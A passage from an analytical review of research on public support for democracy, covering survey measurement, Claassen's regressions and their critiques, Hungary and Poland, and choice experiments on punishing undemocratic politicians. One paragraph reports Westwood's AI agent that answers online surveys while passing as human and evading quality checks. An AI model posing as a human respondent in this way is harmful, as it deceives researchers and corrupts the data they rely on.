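- the army takes over when the government is incompetent
- people obey their rulers

Welzel and Kirsch averaged the answers to these three and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1. Germany and Sweden scored 0.16, while Egypt and Pakistan scored about 0.85. More than a fifth of all respondents gave high ratings to both the authoritarian features and the liberal ones. The usual questions about systems of government barely reveal who accepts the authoritarian features. Among people who did, 54 percent still preferred democratic to authoritarian rule, compared with 63 percent of those who rejected them.

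Welzel and Kirsch concluded that such people are endorsing authoritarian rule when they say they want democracy, but that is too strong for at least some of them. "People obey their rulers" attracted much more agreement than the other two statements, possibly because some respondents took it to mean that people should obey the law. Others may agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, though Welzel and Kirsch checked for contradictory and duplicate answers and thought the problem minor. The abstract of the journal version, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), is more cautious and describes popular understandings of democracy as "ambiguous".

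The low German and Swedish scores suggest that this misunderstanding is a smaller problem in long-established Western democracies, the countries in dispute here. It is harder to dismiss elsewhere. *Democratic Regime Support in Taiwan and South Korea* reports that endorsement of democracy in Asia coexists with acceptance of authoritarian practices. In the four European countries where approval of army rule rose, Wuttke and his co-authors also found that more young people saw an army takeover as a legitimate part of democracy, but only one of their two statistical methods showed this.

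People may also understand democracy well but say they support it because that is the respectable answer. The latest European Values Study contains a hint of this. In some countries, part of the sample filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer. Wuttke's team left these people out of the main analysis, and support among the youngest generation was slightly weaker when they were included. People may find it easier to express lukewarm support on a form than to an interviewer, or the people who agree to fill in forms may differ from those who agree to interviews. In either case, a survey that moves from interviews to the internet could record a fall in support even if nobody has changed their mind.

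### Asking about the parts

One remedy is to leave the word "democracy" out of the questions. Claassen and colleagues wrote 17 questions covering the eight components of V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index and put them to samples in 19 countries in 2022 and 2023. They asked, for example, whether the government should be able to ignore court rulings that people regard as politically biased, or to bend the electoral rules if its opponents have done so before.

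They then checked whether people who supported one component also tended to support the others. The answers fitted a single scale adequately in only six of the samples, including those from the United States, Norway and the Netherlands. National politics often explained the poor fit elsewhere. In Chile and Peru, where there had been violent protests, supporters of liberal democracy were less likely than its opponents to defend disruptive protest. In Hungary, supporters were more likely to question the universal right to vote when "so many voters are poorly informed and easily misled". Viktor Orbán's party had won a series of elections there, so this answer may express frustration with fellow voters more than a settled wish to take away their vote.

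Claassen's team also selected seven questions to form a short scale and compared it with the older measures. The scale's average correlation with preferring democracy to authoritarian rule was 0.28, so one measure accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other. Its correlation with support for a strong leader was −0.52, or about 27 percent of the variation. Satisfaction with democracy was almost unrelated to the scale, at −0.07. Among the older questions, the one about a strong leader is therefore a better indicator of a person's commitment to courts and fair elections than the one about preferring democracy. The new questions are too recent to show whether support for the components is rising or falling.

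Another approach is to count only people who give the democratic answer to every one of several questions. The German Marshall Fund's *Is Democracy Destroying Itself?* classed 41 percent of American adults as consistent supporters of democracy this way. Such a test becomes harder to pass with each added question. If 75 percent of people give the democratic answer to each of three questions, and their answers are unrelated, only 42 percent will pass all three. Real answers are surely related to some extent, but one careless answer is still enough to class a supporter as inconsistent.

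### Who, or what, is answering

Traditional surveys draw people at random from the population. Many cheaper ones use opt-in panels, whose members sign up, usually for payment. These panels attract some people who click through the questions without reading them, and their answers most distort estimates of how common rare opinions are.

Suppose that 5 percent of people of every age favour dictatorship, but that a tenth of the supposedly young respondents are clicking at random and half their clicks land on an answer favouring it. The survey will report

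0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 percent

among the young. If only 2 percent of the supposedly older respondents are clicking at random, the figure for them is 5.9 percent. The survey has nearly doubled support for dictatorship among the young and invented a generation gap. Random clicking would not have moved an opinion that half the population holds. The example assumes that careless respondents more often claim to be young, which could happen if a panel is short of young members and readily accepts anyone who says they are 22.

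The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in which people swap advice on getting into paid surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Much of the answering that looked automated turned out to come from people abroad who knew little English.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys on its own and gives coherent, plausible replies. It passed 99.8 percent of the quality checks he tried, including logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a machine but not for most people. Researchers can therefore no longer take sensible answers as proof that a person gave them.

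Westwood showed what such an agent can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he had overstated the danger and conflated different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a newer study that found no infiltration yet. Both the reply and the newer study have authors with ties to Prolific, which supplies online respondents and so has an interest in the answer, although an outside researcher called the newer study rigorous.

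The American and European trends described above end in 2019 at the latest, before language models could have answered surveys in this way. Future trends are more vulnerable to such answers, particularly if researchers compare new opt-in samples with old random ones. Claassen's team used online quota samples in most of their countries, so a later repeat of their questions would need protection against false answers. A large sample does not help, because the margin of error reflects only the chance involved in drawing a sample.

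### Where "already eroding" is a fair description

It is fair to say that public support for democracy is eroding in the United States. The decline appears in two survey projects and on several questions, and the age gap was still wide in 2025, although most Americans still prefer democracy. Support in South Korea clearly declined between 1996 and 2010, but that is too long ago to show that it is eroding now.

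Rejection of army rule has weakened in France and Britain, while stated support for democracy held steady or grew. Italians became more open to a strong leader between 2008 and 2018. "Eroding" describes those particular attitudes, but it would be misleading to apply it to support for democracy in these countries. On the evidence to 2018, the word is wrong for Germany, the Netherlands and most of the other European democracies in the study. De Simone and colleagues found that support for democracy in the abstract was stable in eight European countries, which gives no reason to revise that conclusion.

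Dissatisfaction should not count as evidence that support for democracy is eroding, because it can grow while support holds steady, as it did in Germany. Trust in parliament, the courts and the civil service is also distinct from support. Over the decade to 2018, it fell in Slovenia but rose in Austria, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Hungary and Poland do not fit the expected pattern. Approval of a strong leader fell in both countries between 2008 and 2018. Over roughly the same years, Hungary's government restricted the media and the opposition, and Poland's tried to control the judges, according to Freedom House, whose downgrades Foa and Mounk list.

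## Country statistics and case histories: does low support come before decline?

Low support for democracy is a warning sign only if it comes before decline. This is hard to check because pollsters ask about democracy in different words and at irregular intervals, and because living in a democracy may itself change what people think of it. Until recently, researchers mostly compared a few dozen countries at a single point in time. Some found that countries with more support were more democratic, while others found that support had little relation to later democracy once they accounted for how democratic each country had been at the start.

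### Turning 52 questions into one number

Claassen (2019), in *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, assembled 3,765 national results from 1,390 surveys, which between them used as many as 52 different questions. The data had large gaps, and even South Africa, which was better covered than most countries, had figures for only 12 of the 22 years from 1996 to 2017.

Claassen filled the gaps with a latent variable model, a statistical method that estimates something unobserved from many different questions. Here the unobserved quantity is a country's support for democracy in a given year. The core of the model is

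expected share giving the democratic answer = L(question + question in this country + support in this country and year)

where L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The first term describes how readily people everywhere agree with a question. The second allows for a question that works differently in one country, perhaps because the word "democracy" has unusual associations there. The third is the quantity Claassen wanted.

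Suppose support in a country falls from 0 to −0.5 on the model's scale. On an easy question, with a first term of 2, the share giving the democratic answer drops from 88 to 82 percent. On a harder question, with a first term of 0, it drops from 50 to 38 percent. Both drops correspond to the same fall in support, so the model can combine surveys that asked different questions.

Claassen also assumed that support each year equals the previous year's support plus a random step, which gives estimates for years without a survey. This produced 2,435 yearly estimates for 135 countries, with between 4 and 29 years for each country. An estimate for 2004 may rest partly on a survey from 2006, which is a drawback when the aim is to find out whether low support came before decline.

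### From this year's support to next year's democracy

The next step was a regression, an equation fitted to the data that predicts each country's democracy score:

democracy this year = constant + φ₁ × democracy last year + φ₂ × democracy the year before + β × support last year + controls + error

or, for country i in year t,

dᵢₜ = α + φ₁dᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + φ₂dᵢ,ₜ₋₂ + βsᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γZᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

Democracy (d) is V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and support (s) is in standard deviations. The controls (Z) are income per head, economic growth, natural resource wealth, the level of democracy in the region and the Muslim share of the population. Because the equation includes a country's recent levels of democracy, β measures whether support helps predict its later level beyond what those recent levels predict.

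Claassen estimated β at 0.264, with a standard error of 0.094. (A standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance, and the usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.) By this estimate, a country whose support falls by one SD should score about a quarter of a point lower the next year. Among countries that were already democracies, the estimate was 0.318.

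This effect is very small, roughly a tenth of the equation's typical error in a country's score, which is about 3 points. The recent American decline was 18 points on this scale, and under this equation no plausible one-year fall in support would produce a drop that large.

The effect accumulates, however, because each year's score feeds into the next. If support falls and stays down, the eventual loss is

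β / (1 − φ₁ − φ₂) = 0.264 / (1 − 1.141 + 0.163) = 0.264 / 0.022 = 12 points

Claassen's own estimate of the eventual loss was 12.1 points, with a range from 6.4 to 19.6, and only about half of it would occur within thirty years. Because the denominator is close to zero, small changes in φ₁ and φ₂ have a large effect on the result. If they added up to 0.968 instead of 0.978, the eventual loss would be 8 points. Claassen called the exercise "extremely hypothetical", since political systems were unlikely to stay the same for three decades. When he looked only at changes within countries, the immediate effect was larger (0.88) and the eventual effect smaller (7.8).

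The standard deviation in these figures measures the spread across countries and years. Claassen and Magalhães measured the generational decline in the United States on a scale of differences between individuals, so their estimate cannot go directly into this equation.

Claassen also added satisfaction with democracy to the statistical model. Among democracies, the estimated effect of satisfaction was 0.000, while the effect of support barely changed, at 0.29. On this evidence, dissatisfaction with how democracy is working does not predict decline.

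### Why democracies and not autocracies?

Claassen concluded that support helps democracies survive but does not help autocracies become democratic. His coefficient for autocracies was 0.090, with a standard error of 0.210, so he could not distinguish it from zero. His plausible explanation is that elected politicians have some reason to respond to public opinion, including opinion about the regime, whereas autocrats can more easily ignore or suppress it.

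Claassen found an effect in democracies, but his data do not settle whether there is one in autocracies. The gap between the two coefficients is 0.228, with a standard error of about 0.24 if the estimates are roughly independent, so chance could easily have produced it. In the version that looks only within countries, the coefficient is larger for autocracies (0.92) than for democracies (0.81), although the estimate for autocracies is not statistically significant.

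### Support as a thermostat

An older theory holds that democracy creates its own support, as people grow up with it and come to value its freedoms. Claassen (2019), in *In the Mood for Democracy?*, used the same kind of estimates to test this against a rival idea, the thermostatic response. On this view, public opinion moves against the direction of change, so support for democracy rises when democracy is cut back and falls when it expands. His main equation was

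change in support = constant + effects of support in the two previous years + b₁ × change in democracy + b₂ × democracy last year + controls + error

The older theory implies that b₂ is positive, and the thermostatic response implies that b₁ is negative. Claassen estimated b₁ at −0.058, with democracy and support both measured in standard deviations (SDs). After he corrected errors in the survey data that Hu, Tai and Solt had pointed out, his estimate was −0.061 (Claassen 2023). At that estimate, a one-SD decline in democracy would raise support by about 0.06 SD in the same year. The evidence that b₂ was positive disappeared when he controlled for corruption.

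The response came almost entirely from changes in judicial and legislative checks and in individual rights. Changes in the electoral side of democracy had no clear effect. Claassen suggested that many people like majority rule but are less fond of courts that overrule the majority or protect groups they dislike.

If he is right, low support is difficult to interpret. It may result from an improvement, for example in a new democracy that has just given its judges more power. High support may be equally misleading, because support would rise once a government had begun to dismantle the checks on its power. Anyone comparing support and democracy in the same year could find the lowest support where institutions were improving.

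Claassen took some comfort from this, since a public that swings back towards democracy should be "something of an obstacle to democratic backsliding", but his own estimates suggest a very small one. An extra 0.06 SD of support, multiplied by the first study's coefficient of 0.318, would restore about 0.02 points out of 100 the following year.

### What happens when support is uncertain

Both studies treated the estimates of support as exact. But a latent variable model gives a range of plausible values for every country and year, and the range is wide where surveys are scarce. Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, repeated the regressions with this uncertainty included. They ran each regression 900 times, each time drawing plausible values of both support and democracy at random for every country and year, and pooled the results. They then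 repeated the analysis with about a third more survey data.

The table gives the estimated effect of support on the next year's democracy score, with standard errors in brackets. The figures come from Tai and colleagues' supplement.

| Analysis | All countries | Democracies only |
|---|---|---|
| Claassen's estimates, treated as exact | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.32 (0.11) |
| Uncertainty included | 1.47 (0.82) | 1.74 (0.89) |
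| Uncertainty included, more surveys | −0.12 (0.39) | −0.03 (0.44) |

None of the effects in the last two rows was statistically significant, although 1.74 is almost exactly on the threshold. The thermostatic response also disappeared. Tai and colleagues concluded that the data supported neither of Claassen's claims. In 2024 they corrected their own work, including by removing 19 surveys that over-represented cities, and reported that their conclusions still held.

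There is no clear evidence of an effect here, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The bottom right-hand figure, −0.03, has a 95 percent range of about −0.90 to 0.83. Claassen's 0.32 is well inside that range, assuming both analyses measure support on the same scale. If the true effect were 0.32, a test with a standard error of 0.44 would detect it only about one time in nine. At the upper end of the range, a lasting one-SD fall in support would eventually lead to a loss of about 17 points, and at the lower end, a gain of about 18.

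The technique of repeated random draws that Tai and colleagues used, called the "method of composition", also has a problem, which Jerzak and Jessee (2025) examined in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*. Errors in measuring a cause usually make its effect look smaller than it is. The random draws add more error, so the technique tends to make the effect look smaller still. In one of their examples, the estimated effect of political knowledge on people's sense of a duty to vote was 0.42 with no correction, 0.20 with the method of composition, and 0.67 with the most complete method available.

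Jerzak and Jessee list Tai and colleagues' work among the prominent uses of the technique but did not rerun the analysis, so nobody knows how much difference a better correction would make. Added noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the coefficient first rose from 0.26 to 1.47 when Tai and colleagues included uncertainty. Several variables in the equation, including past levels of democracy, contain errors, which together can push an estimate up or down.

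The noise probably matters more for the thermostatic response. The analysis with more surveys gave a coefficient of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.006, but this may well be weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. For the larger dataset, Tai and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in V-Dem's scores by adding random errors to them. Most countries' democracy scores hardly change from one year to the next, so if each year's score got a separate error, the difference between two years would consist mostly of error. A regression on those differences would give a coefficient close to zero with a small standard error, even if there were a real effect.

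Other evidence against the thermostatic response does not depend on that technique. Before researchers can estimate support, they must decide which answers on, say, a four-point scale count as supporting democracy, and what to do with people who answer "don't know" or refuse to answer. Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, tested four reasonable options for each decision, which gave 16 combinations. Claassen's combination reproduced his coefficients exactly. But when Hu and colleagues simulated the decades after an increase in democracy, none of the 16 showed a statistically significant drop in support, and 11 showed a significant rise within thirty years.

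Those 11 results come from the same surveys, so they are not 11 separate confirmations that democracy creates its own support. They do show that the thermostatic response is too fragile to justify taking comfort in it or using it to dismiss low support in a survey.

A more basic objection is that support for democracy may not be a single quantity. Hu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *An Incomplete Recipe*, criticised placing whole publics on one line from opposition to wholehearted support. If people can favour elections and also favour a leader who ignores the courts, countries with the same score may differ in whether their publics would accept such a leader, a problem that more surveys and better corrections would not solve.

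Claassen's first study remains the most direct statistical evidence that public support helps democracies last, but it is weak evidence. Anyone who uses his coefficient to estimate a risk should also run the estimate with a coefficient of zero, which assumes that support has no effect.

### Venezuela, Poland and the countries that held

Foa and Mounk offered Venezuela and Poland as cases in which their warning signs appeared before democracy declined. Venezuela fits this pattern at first. They argued that surveys from the mid-1990s already showed considerable hostility to democracy, and in 1998 Venezuelans elected Hugo Chávez, who later dismantled democratic institutions.

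In Claassen's estimates, Venezuelan support for democracy rose soon after Chávez won and kept rising as he attacked democratic institutions. He saw this as a classic thermostatic response, and in this one country it is hard to read the sequence otherwise. But the rise in support did not save Venezuelan democracy. A survey taken a few years into Chávez's presidency would have been more encouraging than one taken before it, even though democracy was by then in much greater danger.

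Poland also partly fits the pattern. Claassen's estimates show support there fluctuating at a fairly low level, and after 2015 the Law and Justice party began bringing the courts under political control. But support was also low in Bulgaria and South Africa, and it fell markedly in the Czech Republic. All three remained democracies throughout Claassen's study period, which ends in 2017. Someone who chose these countries instead of Venezuela and Poland could present low support as harmless.

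Countries with similar levels or trends in public support have also had different outcomes. Claassen found fairly low support in both India and Japan, the two long-standing democracies outside the West, but only India is commonly cited as an example of backsliding. Support softened in both the United States and Canada between 2005 and 2015, and democracy has since declined steeply only in the United States.

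Low support could still raise the risk of decline without making it certain, as smoking does with lung cancer. Exceptions like Japan do not refute this, but Venezuela and Poland cannot confirm it, because that would take a comparison that includes countries where democracy did not decline. Claassen's regression makes such a comparison, and its results are inconclusive.

Low support for democracy might also matter only when someone in power wants to exploit it. A government that doesn't want to control the judges will leave them alone, whatever the public thinks of democracy. If so, the average effect of low support across all governments would understate the danger where a would-be autocrat holds office.

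### Leaders, and the voters who keep them in office

Some political scientists think it is a mistake to look for warnings of democratic decline in public opinion. In *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003), Nancy Bermeo studied democracies that broke down in interwar Europe and in Latin America. She argued that most ordinary citizens had not turned to extremists, and that political and military elites had caused the breakdowns. Larry Bartels made a similar argument about contemporary Europe in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023). He found public opinion largely stable and blamed the decline in Hungary and Poland on leaders who used ordinary election victories to entrench themselves.

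The sequence of events in Hungary supports him. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won in 2010 against a Socialist government discredited by an economic crisis and a leaked speech in which its former prime minister admitted lying to the public. About 53 percent of the vote gave Fidesz two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Fidesz then wrote a new constitution, which it had not campaigned on. Hungarians had voted to remove a bad government, which explains the result without assuming that they had tired of democracy.

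In Poland, Law and Justice won a majority of seats in 2015 with less than 38 percent of the vote, partly because the parties of the left failed to get into parliament. Its victory came after years of economic growth, which does not fit the common view among Western policymakers that citizens lose faith in democracy when it fails to deliver benefits and then elect leaders who undermine it. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, disputes that view. A Polish attachment to unlimited majority rule does not explain much either, because few Poles understood democracy that way in the survey reported in *Democracy I Like*.

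Tai and colleagues thought that their null results lent support to explanations based on elite decisions. But their estimates are too imprecise to support this, because they cannot exclude a large effect of public opinion. They also note Norris's objection that elite explanations overlook how much public demand there is for authoritarian rule.

A better objection is that leaders who keep holding elections need voters to tolerate what they do. *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* (2025) calls citizens the "last bulwark" against such leaders, and treats it as a puzzle that citizens so often fail in that role despite widespread support for democracy. Re-election is better evidence of voters' tolerance than a first victory, when the leader's intentions may still be unclear. In Poland, the Law and Justice government's campaign against judges had been public for years by 2019, when the party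 won again with a larger share of the vote, about 44 percent.

A leader can weaken democracy even if only a minority of voters tolerate what he is doing. Hungary's Fidesz rewrote the electoral rules, then kept its two-thirds majority of seats in 2014 with about 45 percent of the vote. In such a system, average national support for democracy is a poor guide to decline, because the leader depends on his own voters and can stay in power without the goodwill of almost everyone else.

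Voters may also restrain leaders in ways that case histories miss. A prime minister who expects mass protests or defeat at the next election may never introduce a bill to bring the courts under his control. No one would record this as backsliding, so a study of countries where leaders did attack the courts would omit the cases where public opinion was most effective.

Both governments lost power at the polls. In October 2023, Law and Justice came first but lost its majority to a group of opposition parties. Turnout was about 74 percent, the highest in a Polish parliamentary election since the end of communism. In April 2026, after sixteen years in office, Orbán lost to the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. These defeats suggest that the public can still affect the outcome after a leader has begun to dismantle the checks on his power, but they do not show that voters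 acted to defend democracy. Poles also had inflation and a near-total ban on abortion to consider, and Magyar campaigned heavily against corruption and failing public services. About 35 percent of Polish voters still chose Law and Justice in 2023, after eight years of conflict over the courts. In 2025 the candidate it backed won the presidency, which gave him the power to veto laws that would undo the party's changes.

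## Choice experiments: do voters punish politicians who break democratic rules?

Avramovska, Lutz and colleagues report in *How democratically elected politicians get away with autocratizing their country* that 89 percent of Poles agreed in 2021 that democracy is better than any other form of government. Even if everyone who did not agree had voted for Law and Justice in 2023, they would have made up less than half of the 35 percent of voters who chose the party. Unless opinion shifted sharply between those years, most Law and Justice voters preferred democracy, or at least said they did.

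They may have been insincere. Another explanation, from Svolik's *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), is that elections are never about democracy alone. Svolik described Poles in the 2019 election as having to choose between a party that showed little respect for democratic principles but had presided over fast growth and generous welfare, and a more democratic opposition with no such record. A rural conservative could value independent courts and still decide that voting to protect them would mean giving up too much else.

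Svolik finds the same trade-off in a 1966 Gallup survey in Argentina, which asked whether it would be good or bad to ban the Peronists from elections. The Peronists were a popular movement that favoured redistribution. The most educated Argentines had the most to lose from redistribution, and they were the least opposed to the ban, although education usually goes with stronger support for democracy.

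### What a vote for democracy costs

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, put this reasoning into an equation. With a single policy issue, it is

value of a candidate to a voter = −a × (voter's position − candidate's position)² − d × M

Here a is how much the voter cares about the issue, d is how much she cares about democracy, and M is 1 if the candidate breaks a democratic rule and 0 otherwise. Other issues and the candidate's party add terms like the first. She votes for the candidate with the higher value.

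Suppose the issue is taxation, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a = 1 and d = 4. One candidate stands at 4 and the other at 6. If both respect the rules, everyone above 5 votes for the candidate at 6. Now suppose the candidate at 6 promises to ignore court rulings. A voter at 6 values him at 0 − 4 = −4 and his rival at −(6 − 4)² = −4, so she is undecided. Everyone between 5 and 6 prefers his tax policy but votes for his rival.

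If the candidates stand at 2 and 8 instead, only voters between 5 and 5.33 desert the rule-breaker. With voters spread evenly along the scale, he loses 10 percent of the electorate in the first contest and 3.3 percent in the second. He would lose even fewer voters if most of them stood near the ends of the scale, where they would give up the most by switching. Svolik calls polarisation a danger to democracy because it makes voters give up more when they desert their candidate. A politician can therefore get away with more, even though nobody values democracy any less.

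### The American experiment

To find out what price Americans would pay, Graham and Svolik surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and policies on one economic and one social issue all varied at random. In seven of the choices, one candidate also held an undemocratic position:

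- supporting electoral districts that give his party 2 or 10 extra seats despite a decline in the polls
- supporting fewer polling stations in areas that favour the other party
- saying that a governor from his party should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators don't cooperate
- saying that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party appointed
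- saying that the governor should prosecute journalists who accuse him of misconduct without revealing their sources
- saying that the governor should ban far-left or far-right rallies in the state capital

The opponent had a harmless entry in the same place, such as having served on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In four more choices, both candidates had harmless entries. The other five choices were checks and extensions.

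Breaking a democratic rule cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50 to 38.3 percent. The loss ranged from about 10 points for banning rallies to 16 for prosecuting journalists. Respondents punished candidates more severely for underpaying their taxes or having several affairs.

Party loyalty protected candidates who broke democratic rules. In contests between the parties, respondents chose their own party's candidate 63.1 percent of the time when neither candidate broke a rule, and 54.8 percent when their own candidate did. Breaking a rule therefore lost him 13.1 percent of the people who would otherwise have voted for him. Democrats and Republicans were about equally forgiving of their own side.

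Many of these contests would be odd in real life, because random assignment puts some Republicans to the left of their Democratic opponents. Graham and Svolik therefore recalculated the loss for increasingly realistic sets of contests.

| Contests included | Loss (points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| As above, and their policies differ | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
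| As above, and the Republican is to the right on both issues | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

In a 2020 Niskanen Center interview, *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding?*, Graham summed up the study with the last figure, saying that only 3.5 percent of respondents changed their minds in the most realistic contests. The data are too uncertain to support such a firm claim, since the true loss there could be anywhere from zero to more than nine points. However, the model does predict the decline from row to row, because the candidates differ more at each step.

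Graham and Svolik also estimated that democracy carried 18 percent of the weight in these choices, compared with 22 percent for party, 27 percent for economic policy and 33 percent for social policy. Such weights depend on which candidates people are choosing between. If the candidates had differed less over policy, or had proposed cancelling elections, democracy would surely have counted for more.

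### When the lost votes decide an election

Suppose a candidate expects to win by 52% to 48%, but breaking a democratic rule would make 3.5% of all voters switch to his opponent. He would then lose by 48.5% to 51.5%. A candidate who expects to win by 54% to 46% could break the same rule and still win by 50.5% to 49.5%. Each voter who switches takes a vote from the candidate and gives one to his opponent, so he still wins if his expected lead is more than twice the share he loses, or about 7 points.

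Few American legislators face contests that close. Graham and Svolik found that the margin was below 6.9 points in only 5.1 percent of US House districts in 2016 and 15.2 percent in 2018. But a loss of 11.7 points would put any lead below about 23 points at risk.

The outcome also depends on whether deserters stay at home. If they do, the candidate who expected to win by 52 to 48 would still win, by 48.5 to 48. This is a real possibility, because the more strongly respondents favoured an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to say they would abstain. National elections are often much closer than those in House districts, so a loss of this size could defeat a president seeking re-election while most of his allies in Congress kept their seats.

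### Europe and elsewhere

The survey behind the Polish figure at the start of this section also included choice experiments, with 10,001 people in seven countries. Undemocratic candidates lost 7.8 points on average (Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues, 2023, *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right*). The loss was largest in Sweden, at 10 points, and smallest in Spain, at about 6.

Poles punished violations more than most, and candidates who committed them lost an average of 9.2 points. A candidate who wanted to pass laws without parliamentary debate lost 14.5 points in Poland but only 3.3 in Germany. Avramovska and colleagues suggest that Poles had become more aware of the danger because rushed legislation was already an issue in Poland.

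Differences within countries were larger. Supporters of far-right parties punished undemocratic candidates about half as much as mainstream voters did. In the trade-off model, this could be because they care more about their favourite policies (a higher a) or less about democracy (a lower d). Svolik and his co-authors found some evidence in Poland that these voters cared more about policy, especially the rights of same-sex couples, but across the seven countries the main difference was that they gave democracy less weight. In five of the countries, non-voters were about as lenient as far-right supporters.

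The usual survey question barely detects this. When asked how important it is to live in a democracy, supporters of the far right gave ratings only 3 to 9 percent lower than the mainstream. In *Milan Svolik Asks*, a 2026 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, Svolik said that researchers are "badly mismeasuring" how much people care about democracy. By then he had run choice experiments in about 20 countries and found hardly any where voters were indifferent to undemocratic behaviour or rewarded it. He did not dismiss the older question altogether, since people who answer 10 punish violations more than people who answer 2. The answers can be used to rank people by commitment, but not to measure what they would give up for democracy.

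Other researchers have reached compatible results. Frederiksen (2023), in *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People*, used five studies from ten countries. The age gap he found is useful for the dispute over generations because it does not depend on how people interpret a question about "democracy", though it cannot show whether young people will become less lenient as they age. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, pooled earlier experiments and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but warned that the average hides an important subset of contests.

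### Do voters punish real politicians?

The evening before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most absentee voters had already voted. Graham and Svolik compared the change in the Republican vote since 2016 among absentee and election-day voters in 87 precincts. The assault reduced Gianforte's vote share among election-day voters by about 3.6 points, with the largest losses in politically moderate precincts, but he still won by six points. Graham conceded in the Niskanen Center interview that an assault is less clearly undemocratic than the positions in the experiment.

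Denying an election result is a clearer case. Malzahn and Hall (2025), in *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms*, found that Republicans who had denied the 2020 election result ran about 3.2 points behind other Republicans in statewide races, after accounting for how Republican each state was. They found no such gap in House races overall. The statewide figure is close to the 3.5 points in the American experiment, but this may be a coincidence. Candidates were not randomly assigned to deny the result, and those who did may have been weaker in other ways.

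Voters in Istanbul reacted more strongly. In March 2019 the opposition won the mayoral election by about 14,000 votes. The electoral authorities annulled the result after the governing party complained, and the opposition won the repeat election that June by about 800,000. Anger at the annulment is a natural explanation because so little time had passed, although both parties also had three more months to campaign.

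The annulled election may have provoked such a reaction because it was hard to miss. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, a study of 105 elections since 1990 in which leaders who were undermining democracy sought re-election, distinguishes between how many institutions a leader attacks and how visible the attacks are to voters. But voters can see and disapprove of these attacks without voting differently. In *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (2024), a survey experiment in Poland, respondents firmly disliked attacks on electoral institutions, even by candidates they supported, but hardly changed their votes. This was true even of well-informed voters and those with liberal democratic views.

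Voters can more easily desert a politician who breaks democratic rules when they have an acceptable alternative. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Svolik pointed out that Péter Magyar was a conservative, so supporters of Orbán could punish him without voting for the left. Magyar's victory fits that account, but it has other plausible explanations.

### Are the invented choices realistic?

Trevor Incerti's review of experiments on corruption found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in survey experiments and none in field experiments, in which researchers informed voters about real politicians. He thought that survey respondents give the respectable answer and lose nothing by rejecting an invented candidate, but also that many voters in the field experiments may never have taken in the information. Choice experiments reduce the first problem by hiding the violation among other attributes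 and making respondents give up something they want. If these experiments still overstate how much voters punish violations, real voters are even more forgiving than Graham and Svolik thought.

The candidates' positions are also unrealistically clear. A real politician who ignores a court will say that the judges are corrupt, or that the other side did worse, and his supporters may believe him. Svolik replies that before showing respondents any candidates, he tests whether they recognise violations. He describes practices from unnamed countries, such as prosecuting journalists, and asks how democratic they are. Most people who later choose a candidate with such a position have already called it undemocratic, so they seem to know what they are giving up.

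This is a good answer to the suspicion that voters are ignorant, but it only partly answers the objection. Someone may condemn prosecuting journalists in an unnamed country and still believe that the journalists at home are lying. The European test of understanding was also easy. To pass, people only had to rate four democratic practices higher on average than ten undemocratic ones, and between 77 and 85 percent did. Svolik himself considers it an open question what share of voters genuinely misunderstand.

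### What counts as a violation

Ahmed argues in *Is the American Public Really Turning Away from Democracy?* that these experiments lump together very different acts. She separates breaches of the law, breaches of unwritten norms, breaches of democratic ideals, and legal changes that entrench those in power. She also asks whether an act is new. Drawing districts for partisan advantage is harmful, but American politicians have done it since at least 1812, so tolerating it is not evidence of decline.

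Ahmed then ranked Graham and Svolik's violations by the threat they pose. She put ignoring the courts first and prosecuting journalists second, with executive orders and partisan districts last. Respondents had punished the two gravest violations most, by 14.1 and 16.1 points, and the two mildest by about 10.5. The public may therefore be more discerning than the overall average suggests.

She acknowledges that her ranking is open to dispute. Someone who thinks legal entrenchment is the main danger today would rank partisan districts higher, which would make respondents look less discerning. Graham and Svolik chose small, mostly legal steps because elected leaders usually dismantle democracy that way.

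Ahmed also objects that respondents judge each act in isolation, whereas backsliding consists of many acts that look harmless on their own. Accepting an executive order does not mean accepting the end of democracy. She recommends telling respondents what is at stake, but concedes that real voters often lack that context. She is right that the experiments can mislead us about what people value, but leaving out the context may be more realistic when the aim is to predict how they will vote.

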